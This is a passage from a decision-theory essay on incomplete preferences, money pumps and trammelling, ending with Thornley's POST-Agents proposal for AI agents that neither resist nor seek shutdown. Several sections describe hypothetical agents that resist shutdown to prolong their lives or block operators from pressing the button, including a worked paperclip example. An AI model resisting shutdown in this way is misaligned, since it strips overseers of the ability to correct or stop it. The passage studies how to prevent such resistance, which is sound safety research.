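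Mira values each good linearly and neither likes nor dislikes risk. If the prizes in a lottery differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, she is therefore indifferent between the lottery and its average prize for certain. Lederman calls this assumption Unidimensional Expectations. It does not apply directly to the Hard Game, whose prizes differ in both goods, but together with Independence it determines what she should think of it:

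1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even mixture of those two gambles, which gives a one-in-four chance each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Now improve two of the prizes, changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved lottery to the old one, and therefore to (0, 0).
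4. Regroup the improved lottery. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). The prizes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2).
5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved lottery and an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. She therefore prefers the Hard Game to (0, 0).

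Negative Dominance forbids this preference, since she does not prefer either prize of the Hard Game to (0, 0).

The proof assumes a set of outcomes rich enough that the amount of one good can vary while the other stays fixed. It also assumes that Mira is unsure both about giving up marbles for matchsticks and about the reverse trade. If her preferences were complete and linear, at least one of the two trades would be better than (0, 0), and the Hard Game would raise no difficulty.

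Lederman proves that the conflict remains if large enough gains in one good can make up for losses in the other. It also remains if Mira values extra matchsticks less the more she has, or if she dislikes risk, provided two conditions hold. Every lottery over a single good must be as good as some certain amount of that good, and for any amount between a better and a worse one, some lottery between those two must be as good as that amount.

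### Keeping Independence

Someone who keeps Independence has to explain why Mira should prefer a gamble when she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has. Lederman finds this bizarre. If Mira could choose freely among (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), she would have no preference. But if she must choose between (0, 0) and a coin flip between the other two, she is supposed to clearly prefer the flip, although she does not value coin flips in themselves.

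Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between pay packages. The plain offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery offer is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly could sensibly prefer the plain offer, even if she does not prefer it to either package in the mystery offer. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that Negative Dominance puts too much weight on how whole outcomes rank and too little on the money and holidays that make them good.

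V-admissibility makes Mira's preference less strange. If her valuations are weighted sums of the two goods, (0, 0) is not best on any of them when both trades are available, so the rule already forbids choosing it. Lederman considers this explanation but rejects it because the rule permits (0, 0) when either trade is the only alternative. Anyone who accepts this failure of expansion consistency for the orchestra job can also accept it for Mira's choice.

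The explanation does not extend to the pay packages. Suppose the employee's valuations of a day of holiday range from $1,000 to $4,000. The $200,000 package is best at $1,000 a day, the plain offer at $2,000 and the $100,000 package at $4,000, so V-admissibility permits all three. Yet when the choice is between the plain offer and a coin flip between the other two packages, V-admissibility forbids the coin flip. Her reason for preferring the plain offer is that the coin flip is worse in expectation at every price she might put on a day of holiday. That seems a good enough reason, and a similar one supports the Hard Game, in which Mira gains one matchstick and one marble on average.

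### Keeping Negative Dominance

Someone who keeps Negative Dominance can still have a fairly strong theory of choice under risk. Lederman proves that the principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and with treating a lottery as equal to its average prize whenever the agent can rank all its prizes against one another. On this theory, Mira would take the $20 in Hare's case and would not prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0).

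But Independence has to fail in at least one of the steps that use it, and in the theory Lederman constructs, it fails in both. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the two single-good gambles, but not between (0, 0) and an even mixture of them. People who reject Independence usually do so because of risk aversion, following an example by the economist Maurice Allais, but that reason does not apply to Mira, who is risk-neutral. Lederman knows of no good explanation for these failures and remains undecided between the two principles.

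One could also conclude that rational preferences must be complete, which would remove the conflict. Lederman thinks the conflict only weakly supports this conclusion. The conflict concerns how to extend preferences from outcomes to lotteries, and it may have little bearing on whether there is always a fact about which outcome is better.

### Sets of expected utilities

An agent satisfies Independence if she prefers one lottery to another whenever it has a higher expected utility on every utility function in some set. A mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of its parts' expected utilities, so replacing one part with something better on every function improves the whole lottery on every function. If Unidimensional Expectations also holds, an agent like Mira must reject Negative Dominance. Mira already violates it, because her two valuations make her prefer the coin flip between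 a and b to c.

Lederman shows that a set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance if we give up Unidimensional Expectations. The set in the proof contains every function on which having more of either good is never worse. But one of these functions assigns 1 to any outcome with at least as much of both goods as Mira has now, and 0 to everything else. With that function in her set, she would not prefer a gamble with equal chances of gaining a hundred matchsticks and losing one to keeping what she has. Few people would accept that result in order to keep Negative Dominance.

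Whether maximality permits c therefore depends on how the woman compares lotteries. If she uses expected values on each valuation, she prefers the coin flip to c when c is at (4, 4), so maximality forbids c whenever she can commit herself to the coin. If she accepts Negative Dominance instead, she doesn't prefer any lottery between a, b and c to c itself, so maximality permits c even when every such lottery is available. The middle option then stays permissible on every menu of this kind, but she has to give up Independence or stop valuing lotteries over a single good at their average.

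## Sequences of choices, money pumps and rules that remember

Offers often come one at a time, and an offer the woman turns down may not come back. Suppose she has Y+, the better-paid legal job, and a recruiter offers to swap it for X, the clarinettist's career. If she accepts, the recruiter then offers to swap X for Y and keeps the difference in salary.

She has no preference against either swap, so if she applies maximality to each offer as it arrives, she may accept both and end up with Y when she could have kept Y+. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of irrational preferences and uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.

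Someone with a complete ranking who prefers Y+ to Y would never accept both swaps. If she ranks X at least as high as Y+, she prefers X to Y and refuses the second swap. If she ranks Y+ above X, she refuses the first.

The woman can still end up with Y even if she knows about both offers in advance. She can see that the possible outcomes are Y+, X and Y. Maximality excludes Y, so she may plan on either Y+ or X. But if she plans on X, only X and Y are left when the second offer arrives, and Y is permissible again. V-admissibility permits the same options at each stage, so it has the same problem.

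V-admissibility also has a milder problem that maximality avoids. It forbids the orchestra job c when the clarinettist's career a and the lawyer's career b are both available, but permits it when only one of them is. If she has to decide about a first and turns it down, intending to take b, she may then take c instead, ending up with a career that the rule excluded at the start. This is not a money pump, because she prefers neither a nor b to c.

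### Pumps that permit a loss and pumps that force one

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The recruiter's scheme is not forcing, because the woman may keep Y+ or stop at X. If she stops at X, the recruiter has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He still thinks that accepting both swaps is irrational, and he argues that the mistake is giving up Y+:

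1. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because she pays for something she could have kept for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational, because Y+ has gone and she has no preference between X and Y.
4. The first swap is therefore irrational if she goes on to make the second.
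5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she actually does later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if she then keeps X.

Gustafsson concludes that an agent should not choose a path that may lead, through permissible choices, to something worse than the alternative but cannot lead to anything she prefers to it. This precaution protects her from the recruiter's two offers, but a longer scheme exploits it. Let Y− be the legal job at a still lower salary and X− the clarinettist's career on worse terms. She cannot rank any version of law against any version of music. She starts with Y+ and knows that up to four offers are coming.

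| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | She gets Y | She goes on to the second offer |
| Second | She gets Y− | She goes on to the third offer |
| Third | She gets X | She goes on to the fourth offer |
| Fourth | She gets X− | She keeps Y+ |

She works backwards from the fourth offer, where she may choose either Y+ or X−. At the third, declining may therefore lead to X−, which is worse than X, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to X, so caution requires her to accept. At the second, she is effectively choosing between Y− and X, and may choose either. At the first, declining may lead to Y−, which is worse than Y, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to Y, so she has to accept. She ends up with Y, although she could have kept Y+ by declining every offer. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could chain such schemes together and make her pay a large sum to avoid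 them.

Someone who never looked ahead would refuse the first offer because she prefers the job she already has. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves more generally that no sequence of offers can compel an agent to take a sure loss if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it applies Strong Maximality to one offer at a time. This does not contradict Gustafsson, whose scheme relies on the agent worrying about its later choices.

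The woman would decline all four offers if she could count on herself to keep Y+ at the end. Gustafsson considers a similar reply to the recruiter's first scheme, in which she follows a fixed tie-breaking rule and is certain she will stop at X. He answers that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs, so giving up Y+ is irrational anyway. But he allows predictions about later choices to affect what is rational now, and if she has good reason to be sure she will stop at X, giving up Y+ doesn't seem to be a mistake. She does need some reason to expect she will stop there, though, since she doesn't prefer X to Y.

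### Sticking to a plan

An agent may make a choice because she planned to. Resolute choice means following such a plan even when she would have chosen differently without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

On one version, the agent follows her plan even when she prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. On another, adopting a plan changes her preferences, which he thinks concedes that her original preferences were at fault. On a third, she cannot deviate from her plan. But the option of binding herself was not part of the original problem, and an exploiter could make it expensive.

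Two more versions assume that she cares about her past. She might value keeping to her plans, or prefer Y to "Y when I could have had Y+". This resembles the finer descriptions that explained why the dinner guest left the last apple. Gustafsson accepts that we should distinguish outcomes when someone can rationally care about the difference, but he denies that she can rationally care about this one, because he regards the loss of Y+ as a sunk cost once it is gone.

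The last version, which he calls the Conservative Approach, is less demanding, because the agent follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This is enough for someone whose only problem is a gap in her preferences, though it would not help someone with cyclic preferences, who may prefer to depart from any safe plan. If the woman gave up Y+ to become a clarinettist, she does not prefer Y to X when the recruiter returns, so she keeps X. If she plans to keep Y+ in the longer scheme, she never prefers to accept an offer.

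### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, gives similar protection by keeping track of what was available earlier. It starts from Strong Maximality, which agrees with maximality whenever weak preference is transitive. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- Strong Maximality permits it among the plans that are still available.
- The agent did not previously have another such plan that it prefers to this one.

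The second condition forbids the woman from choosing Y after she has given up Y+. It narrows her choice only when her preferences leave several options open, so it never makes her choose something she likes less than another available option.

Elliott Thornley proposes a similar rule in the comments on *Why Not Subagents* and calls it Caprice. Under Caprice, an agent should not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Thornley derives from this rule the policy of never settling for an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down.

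Under either rule, the permissible options depend on past menus as well as the current one. Suppose X+ is the clarinettist's career on better terms, and the woman must now choose between X and Y.

| What she turned down earlier | What she may choose now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | X or Y |
| Y+ | X |
| X+ | Y |

Her preferences and menu are the same in every row, so a choice rule in the sense used so far would have to permit the same options each time. Dynamic Strong Maximality is such a rule only if we treat all the plans available at the start as one large menu.

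Contraction consistency then ensures that the woman can always carry out a permissible plan, because the plan's outcome stays permissible as her options narrow. The only risk is that worse outcomes also become permissible, which the second condition prevents.

V-admissibility also satisfies contraction consistency, so a similar rule is possible for it. The woman could refuse any option that V-admissibility excluded from an earlier menu. This would stop her from taking c after turning down a. Dynamic Strong Maximality would not, because it excludes options based only on preferences, and she prefers neither a nor b to c.

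### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Opportunism is the stronger condition, and the woman violates it if she accepts both of the recruiter's swaps.

At each point, a naive chooser follows a plan that is still available and that it finds permissible, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. Petersen proves that if this agent knows what choices are coming and uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at the start exactly when the rest of the plan is permissible at every later point. The agent can therefore reach all the outcomes that Strong Maximality permits from the whole set, and no others.

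The result also holds when chance affects what happens, if the agent has a single probability function and its preferences between plans do not change along the way. The agent must also evaluate a plan with an uncertain continuation by averaging over the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities, and the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proofs do not cover agents with several probability functions, for whom Levi designed E-admissibility.

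A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by working backwards. When several later choices are permissible, Petersen uses a procedure proposed by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent works through the problem once for each permissible choice, compares the results and selects a plan, which it follows unless it has a positive reason to deviate. Gustafsson's cautious agent can end up paying because it has no confidence in its later choices.

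A sophisticated chooser that follows Strong Maximality can fail to be opportunistic if its preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot rank A against C. It can take C now or choose between A and B later. It knows it would choose A over B, so it is effectively choosing between C and A, and it may take C even though it could have had B, which it prefers to C. Petersen proves that working backwards with Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this fault.

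For sophisticated choosers, the result under uncertainty no longer requires an event's probability to be independent of later plans, so it covers some problems in which a predictor has already responded to what the agent will do. The result needs no separate proof for resolute choosers, because they carry out a plan that was permissible at the start.

### Is the lost offer a sunk cost?

Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because he thinks only the options an agent can still reach should matter. Two women might both have to choose between X and Y, though only one of them once turned down Y+. They have the same preferences and face the same two futures, so he sees no reason why only one of them should be free to choose Y.

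Gustafsson argues this further using the fourth offer in his longer scheme. The woman declined X at the third offer and now has to choose between Y+ and X−. She never preferred a plan ending in Y+ to one ending in X−. Her only reason for not planning to take X− was that she could have had X, and that reason no longer applies now that X is gone. Taking X− would make it look foolish to have declined X, but he thinks this does not count against taking X− now.

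Thornley's reply in the comments is about a different question, whether a capable agent would have to give up its gaps. Money-pump arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents will come to maximise expected utility because they will see no other way to avoid choosing dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own preferences than another available strategy. An agent that remembers what it has turned down also avoids these strategies, so it doesn't have this reason to change. Even if remembering is irrational, the agent loses nothing it values by doing it.

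It is also somewhat odd to call it a sunk-cost mistake when a woman refuses Y because she once turned down Y+. People who let sunk costs guide them usually end up worse off, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. She still has X, and there is nothing on the menu she prefers to X.

Gustafsson is probably right that rationality does not require her to remember. If she took Y, it would be hard to say what she had done wrong at that moment. But he accepts that the Conservative Approach conflicts with his principle only if we treat it as a requirement. She may adopt it as a habit, and if she can rely on that habit, she does not need the caution that his longer scheme exploits. The scheme therefore shows that preference gaps are dangerous for an agent who cannot predict how she will choose between unranked options, but not that every agent with gaps is unable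 to predict this.

### Keeping what one has

A simpler rule, called a status quo rule, is to trade only for something one prefers. The agent has to remember only what it currently holds. The woman keeps Y+ when the recruiter offers X, so she never loses the extra salary. John Wentworth once used such a rule to argue that an agent could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. His example was an agent that would not trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom.

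But a status quo rule can make an agent miss gains. Suppose the woman starts with Y and can swap it for X and then X for Y+. She does not prefer X to Y, so she refuses the first swap and never gets the higher salary. If she knows about both offers, Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids that refusal. It lets her end up with X or Y+, and she has to swap Y for X to get either.

Wentworth changed his mind because of missed gains like this one. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and David Lorell argue that a system with gaps has an incentive to fill them. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

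| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David accept an exchange only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom and another between anchovy and pepperoni. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

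They could do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto over the first exchange with some probability, and David gives up his over the second with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same.

For example, suppose they expect 30 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 60 chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni. If John always allows the first exchange and David allows the second exchange half the time, they gain 30 anchovy pizzas and give up 30. Overall, they exchange 30 mushroom pizzas for 30 pepperoni ones, which both prefer.

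Wentworth and Lorell argue that some such improvement is possible whenever a system prefers one state to another and cannot rank a third against either. A system that keeps making these improvements will stop only when one utility function can represent its preferences. They apply the same reasoning to a single agent that can commit itself or change its own preferences. In the pizza example, the improvement only moves probability from a worse pizza to a better one, so it does not depend on comparing John's utility with David's, and even someone who accepts Negative Dominance can favor it.

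### Does remembering make the contract unnecessary?

Thornley replies that the contract improves on the veto but not on every rule for agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that follows Caprice and foresees both exchanges will already trade mushroom for anchovy, because stopping at mushroom is worse than going on to pepperoni, so it has nothing to gain from the contract. An agent that doesn't foresee the second exchange may miss out on pepperoni, but it has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed.

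Wentworth and Lorell's argument does apply when a designer that can look ahead builds an agent that cannot. They suggest that the designer could be evolution or a training process. Thornley replies that filling the gaps in the agent's preferences may not help even then. Suppose that in half the cases choosing X leads to an offer of Y+, so choosing Y is a mistake, and in the other half choosing Y leads to an offer of X+, so choosing X is a mistake. If the agent chooses Y with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first kind of case makes up 60% of the total, always choosing X lowers that chance to 40%, but teaching the agent to look ahead would do better.

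Wentworth objects that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come, and that small, fully known decision problems are a poor model of the world. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If the agent has a 50% chance of being offered Y+ after choosing X, and would accept the offer with probability p, then choosing X gives Y+ with probability 0.5p and X otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with Y and avoid any lottery that is worse than another available one.

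This answers the objection, but treating uncertain offers as lotteries also supports part of Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion. Suppose an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might meet, can randomise over policies, and compares policies by their expected values on a convex set of valuations. Under the conditions given earlier for lotteries, every maximal policy is best on at least one valuation in the set, so an agent with only that valuation could have chosen the same policy. Someone watching an agent with incomplete preferences carry out a maximal policy may therefore be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences.

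The agent's preferences may still be incomplete. It may have had many permissible policies, each best on a different valuation, and it could have chosen any of them. The dispute about trammelling is over whether that freedom matters.

### Trammelling

Trammelling occurs when past choices make an agent with incomplete preferences act as if they were complete. A rule that depends on past choices seems likely to cause this, since each option the agent turns down may rule out others later. When a commenter objected that Caprice adds a preference with each decision, Thornley agreed that this moves the agent towards completeness, but added that the agent would first have to face a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

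Petersen argues that there is no trammelling when the agent knows what choices are coming. In that case, Dynamic Strong Maximality permits every outcome that was maximal at the start. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that is hungry and thirsty and cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way.

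Choices that the agent did not foresee are harder cases. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices offer only outcomes that were available before, but new outcomes can cause it. Suppose the woman turned down Y+ to become a clarinettist, and years later a firm unexpectedly offers her Y. She has no preference between X and Y. But because she once turned down Y+, which is better than Y, the rule makes her keep X whenever a firm offers her Y, as if she preferred X to Y.

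Petersen proves a limit on trammelling, in which an agent's history determines its choices. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive, that chance plays no part, and that the options fall into classes, such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class then stays free of trammelling. With ten classes, there are always at least ten options among which the agent's history never determines the choice.

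The woman's preferences probably do not meet this condition. If the legal salary were high enough, she would prefer law to X. She could then rank that job against both X and Y+, which would put all three in one class even though she cannot rank X against Y+. An agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length can meet the condition, with one class for each length. But the guarantee covers only the best option in each class. If the agent is rarely offered those options, its history may still determine many of its choices.

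In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth mainly objects that these results are about the wrong thing. As he understands the rule, the agent picks one of several permissible plans at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He calls this moving all the trammelling to the first moment. Suppose one permissible plan ends with someone pressing the shutdown button and another ends with nobody pressing it. An agent that settles on the second plan may stop its operators from pressing the button, even though the first was also permissible.

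Petersen replies that what is permissible at the start reveals which options the agent has gaps between. The choices of an agent with gaps also differ from those of an agent with complete preferences over more than one plan. If the woman is offered a menu of Y, Y+ and X on several occasions, she may choose X on one and Y+ on another. An agent who is indifferent between X and Y+ may do the same, but adding X+ to the menu would rule out Y+ for that agent and would not for her.

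That is a good answer to the claim that her preferences have become complete, but it does not address Wentworth's worry about shutdown. An agent that could have chosen otherwise may still carry out a plan that includes blocking the button. Petersen accepts that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and notes that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements. Thornley claims that trammelling cannot overturn a strict preference against resisting shutdown. Whether the agent has such a preference depends on how it compares lotteries over histories of different lengths.

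## What the POST-Agents Proposal needs from a choice rule

To keep an agent from resisting shutdown, its designers would have to give it a preference against resisting, and the agent would have to follow a choice rule that respects that preference.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that did nothing would meet the first two conditions, so the difficulty is meeting them with an agent that is also useful.

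### Why complete preferences are a problem

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It may have a short or a long life before shutdown, and in either case it may discover from zero to five facts. To do its job well, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least among lives of the same length.

If the agent's preferences are also complete and transitive, it will usually care how long it lives. Suppose it lacks a preference between a short life and a long life with three facts each. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so it must be indifferent. By transitivity, it then prefers a long life with four facts to a short life with three, and a short life with four to a long life with three. It can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one.

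Thornley proves a general version of this result. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and do not vary with the menu. If it lacks a preference between two lotteries, then whenever it prefers a third lottery to one of them, it also prefers that lottery to the other. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that, under some further conditions, such as the agent wanting a higher chance of whatever it prefers, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that.

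The agent may even give up discoveries to do so. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, which takes only a little patience. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after discovering 50 facts and surviving one more timestep in which it discovers nothing. By transitivity, it would rather survive and discover 101 facts at the second timestep than shut down after discovering 50 at the first. It would give up 50 facts to avoid an early shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

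### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The POST-Agents Proposal calls for agents with incomplete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines a trajectory as a possible life of an artificial agent, and its length as the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

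Let ⟨1, 2⟩ be a trajectory in which the agent makes one paperclip, then two more, and then shuts down. A POST-agent that cares only about paperclips prefers ⟨1, 2⟩ to ⟨0, 2⟩, but has no preference between either of them and the shorter trajectory ⟨1⟩. This is the same pattern as X, Y and Y+, except that no number of extra paperclips would make the agent prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one.

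Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when those are the only two options, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, an agent cannot choose the less preferred of two options, so it needs a separate choice rule only for larger menus.

Thornley argues that capable agents never choose between trajectories whose lengths are certain, because every action leaves some chance of each length. This is a reply to the worry that a POST-agent would probably resist shutdown about half the time, since resisting leads to a long trajectory and allowing shutdown leads to a short one. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero and updated by conditioning on its evidence, no evidence could persuade it that the length was possible. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything at that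 length and gain nothing otherwise.

Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" when they give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths. A lottery with a 1% chance of early shutdown and one with a 99% chance can be same-length. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, which POST alone does not guarantee.

Designers could train this condition directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST. If two lotteries share no lengths, Negative Dominance rules out a preference between them, because the agent prefers no outcome of one to any outcome of the other. If they share some lengths but not all, Thornley argues that a preference between them would lead to a cycle. The argument assumes that an agent with any such preference would also have preferences in the clearest cases, where one option is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse.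 Consider six options with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A is better than B in the first two states, and in the third the agent has no preference between them because the lengths differ. Each option is better than the next in two states and worse in none, and F is better than A in the same way. If a two-thirds chance of a better result is enough for a preference, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. Thornley avoids the cycle by denying that the agent has a preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap. If the agent requires a probability above two thirds, a longer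 table produces a similar cycle.

### From POST to Neutrality

Suppose an ice cream shop offers a free cone to a customer who has no preference between any of the flavours, and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, the customer will presumably keep the dollar. Thornley generalises this to a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, under which an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to give something up to shift probability among them.

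To apply the principle to shutdown, we divide each option into what it gives the agent at each trajectory length. The agent has no preference between the parts at different lengths, so it prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them, a property called Neutrality. More precisely, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y at every possible length and better at one or more, the agent chooses X over Y.

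Thornley illustrates Neutrality with a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to survive to make two at the second.

| | Total if shut down after one timestep | Total if shut down after two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

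An agent that maximised its expected total would choose Resist, but a neutral agent chooses Allow, because 1 is better than 0 and 3 is better than 2. The neutral agent may know that resisting would extend its life, but that gives it no reason to resist.

This reasoning resembles a well-known mistake. In an example by the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you return to find the windshield intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid. Yet you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer paying $10 and having an intact windshield to paying nothing and having a smashed one, whereas a POST-agent has no preference between surviving with two paperclips and shutting down early with one.

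This answers the objection if the agent is indifferent between lengths, but if the agent has a preferential gap between them, the answer also needs the principle about costly shifts. Suppose a lottery will assign the woman to music or law, and she can pay a little to make music much more likely. Paying is worthwhile on her music valuation and a mistake on her law valuation. If she compares lotteries by their expected scores on both valuations, she has no preference about paying. Under the principle, she should prefer not to pay, so the principle goes beyond the claim that she has a gap.

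Thornley expects training to teach agents the principle. For example, an agent that fetches coffee should not bribe a barista to hand it the left of two identical cups. But a user is indifferent between identical cups, so the example does not show that agents would learn to apply the principle to preferential gaps.

### The clause that rules out resistance

Neutrality compares two options at a time. To cover larger menus, Thornley adds a version of maximality with two clauses:

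1. The agent never chooses a lottery when it prefers another available one.
2. The agent chooses at random among all the remaining lotteries.

The proof also relies on Thornley's costly-resistance condition. This holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that has the same possible lengths, is at least as good at every length and is better at one or more. Thornley thinks the condition almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goals. It would not hold for an agent that valued resistance for its own sake.

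If the condition holds, then for any way of resisting shutdown, R, there is a way of allowing it, A, that Neutrality requires the agent to prefer to R. By the first clause, the agent does not choose R, whatever else is on the menu. This is true of every way of resisting, so the agent allows shutdown. Seeking shutdown usually uses resources too, and a parallel argument shows that the agent will not do that either.

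The proof never uses the second clause, so it doesn't matter how the agent chooses among the remaining options or whether its rule excludes some of them. Any rule that meets the first clause is sufficient, including Strong Maximality and even Gerasimou's rule, which lets decoys influence the agent's choice.

### Testing V-admissibility

Thornley does not discuss V-admissibility, and the calculations in this part are not Thornley's. Whether V-admissibility also rules out resistance depends on what we count as the agent's valuations.

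We might start with expected utility functions. Suppose each valuation scores a trajectory by its total paperclips, plus a bonus b if the trajectory is long, and that b can be any number, positive or negative. Every valuation then ranks trajectories of the same length by paperclips. For any short trajectory and any long one, some bonuses favour the long one and others favour the short one. The agent therefore satisfies POST. The two options score

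Allow: 1.2 + 0.1b

Resist: 1.8 + 0.9b

Resist scores higher than Allow whenever b is above −0.75, so V-admissibility permits it. Maximality would also permit it if we still derived the agent's preferences from these valuations. The two rules always permit the same options from a menu of two, and the agent has no preference between Allow and Resist, since a large enough penalty for long trajectories would favour Allow.

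This agent also has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If one lottery gives a higher chance of a long trajectory than another, a large enough bonus favours the first and a large enough penalty favours the second. But the agent lacks the preference against paying to shift probability. Each valuation supports paying for a shift towards whichever length it favours, as the woman's music valuation did.

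Removing some of the bonuses cannot fix this, because no expected utility function respects Neutrality. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be short trajectories, from best to worst, and let l₂ and l₃ be long trajectories, with l₂ better than l₃. Suppose a function u agrees with all of a neutral agent's preferences.

1. Neutrality favours any lottery between s₁ and l₃ over any lottery between s₂ and l₃, as long as every trajectory in each has a positive probability. Let the chance of s₁ in the first approach 0 and the chance of s₂ in the second approach 1. The expected utilities approach u(l₃) and u(s₂), so u(l₃) ≥ u(s₂).
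2. Neutrality also favours any lottery between s₂ and l₂ over any lottery between s₃ and l₂. Let the chance of s₂ in the first approach 1 and the chance of s₃ in the second approach 0. This gives u(s₂) ≥ u(l₂).
3. Together, these give u(l₃) ≥ u(s₂) ≥ u(l₂). Since l₂ is better than l₃, u(l₂) cannot be lower than u(l₃), so all three must be equal. But then u does not rank l₂ above l₃, which contradicts the agent's preference.

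If valuations must be expected utility functions that agree with the agent's preferences, a neutral agent has no valuations, so V-admissibility permits no options. Thornley reaches a related conclusion by showing that neutral agents violate Independence. Suppose X gives a short trajectory worth $1 with probability 0.8 and a long one worth $6 otherwise. Y gives a short trajectory worth $1 with probability 0.2 and a long one worth $5 otherwise. A neutral agent prefers X, because X ties with Y at the short length and is better at the long one. Now suppose each lottery is mixed evenly with a certain long trajectory worth $1. If the trajectory is long, X's mixture is worth about $1.83 on average and Y's about $2.78, so the agent prefers Y's mixture.

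### Valuations that ignore the chance of each length

A different kind of valuation can represent Neutrality. With two possible trajectory lengths, we can write an option as a pair of numbers, its expected result if the trajectory is short and if it is long. Allow is (1, 3) and Resist is (0, 2). Each valuation puts some weight w on the first number and 1 − w on the second, regardless of how likely each length is.

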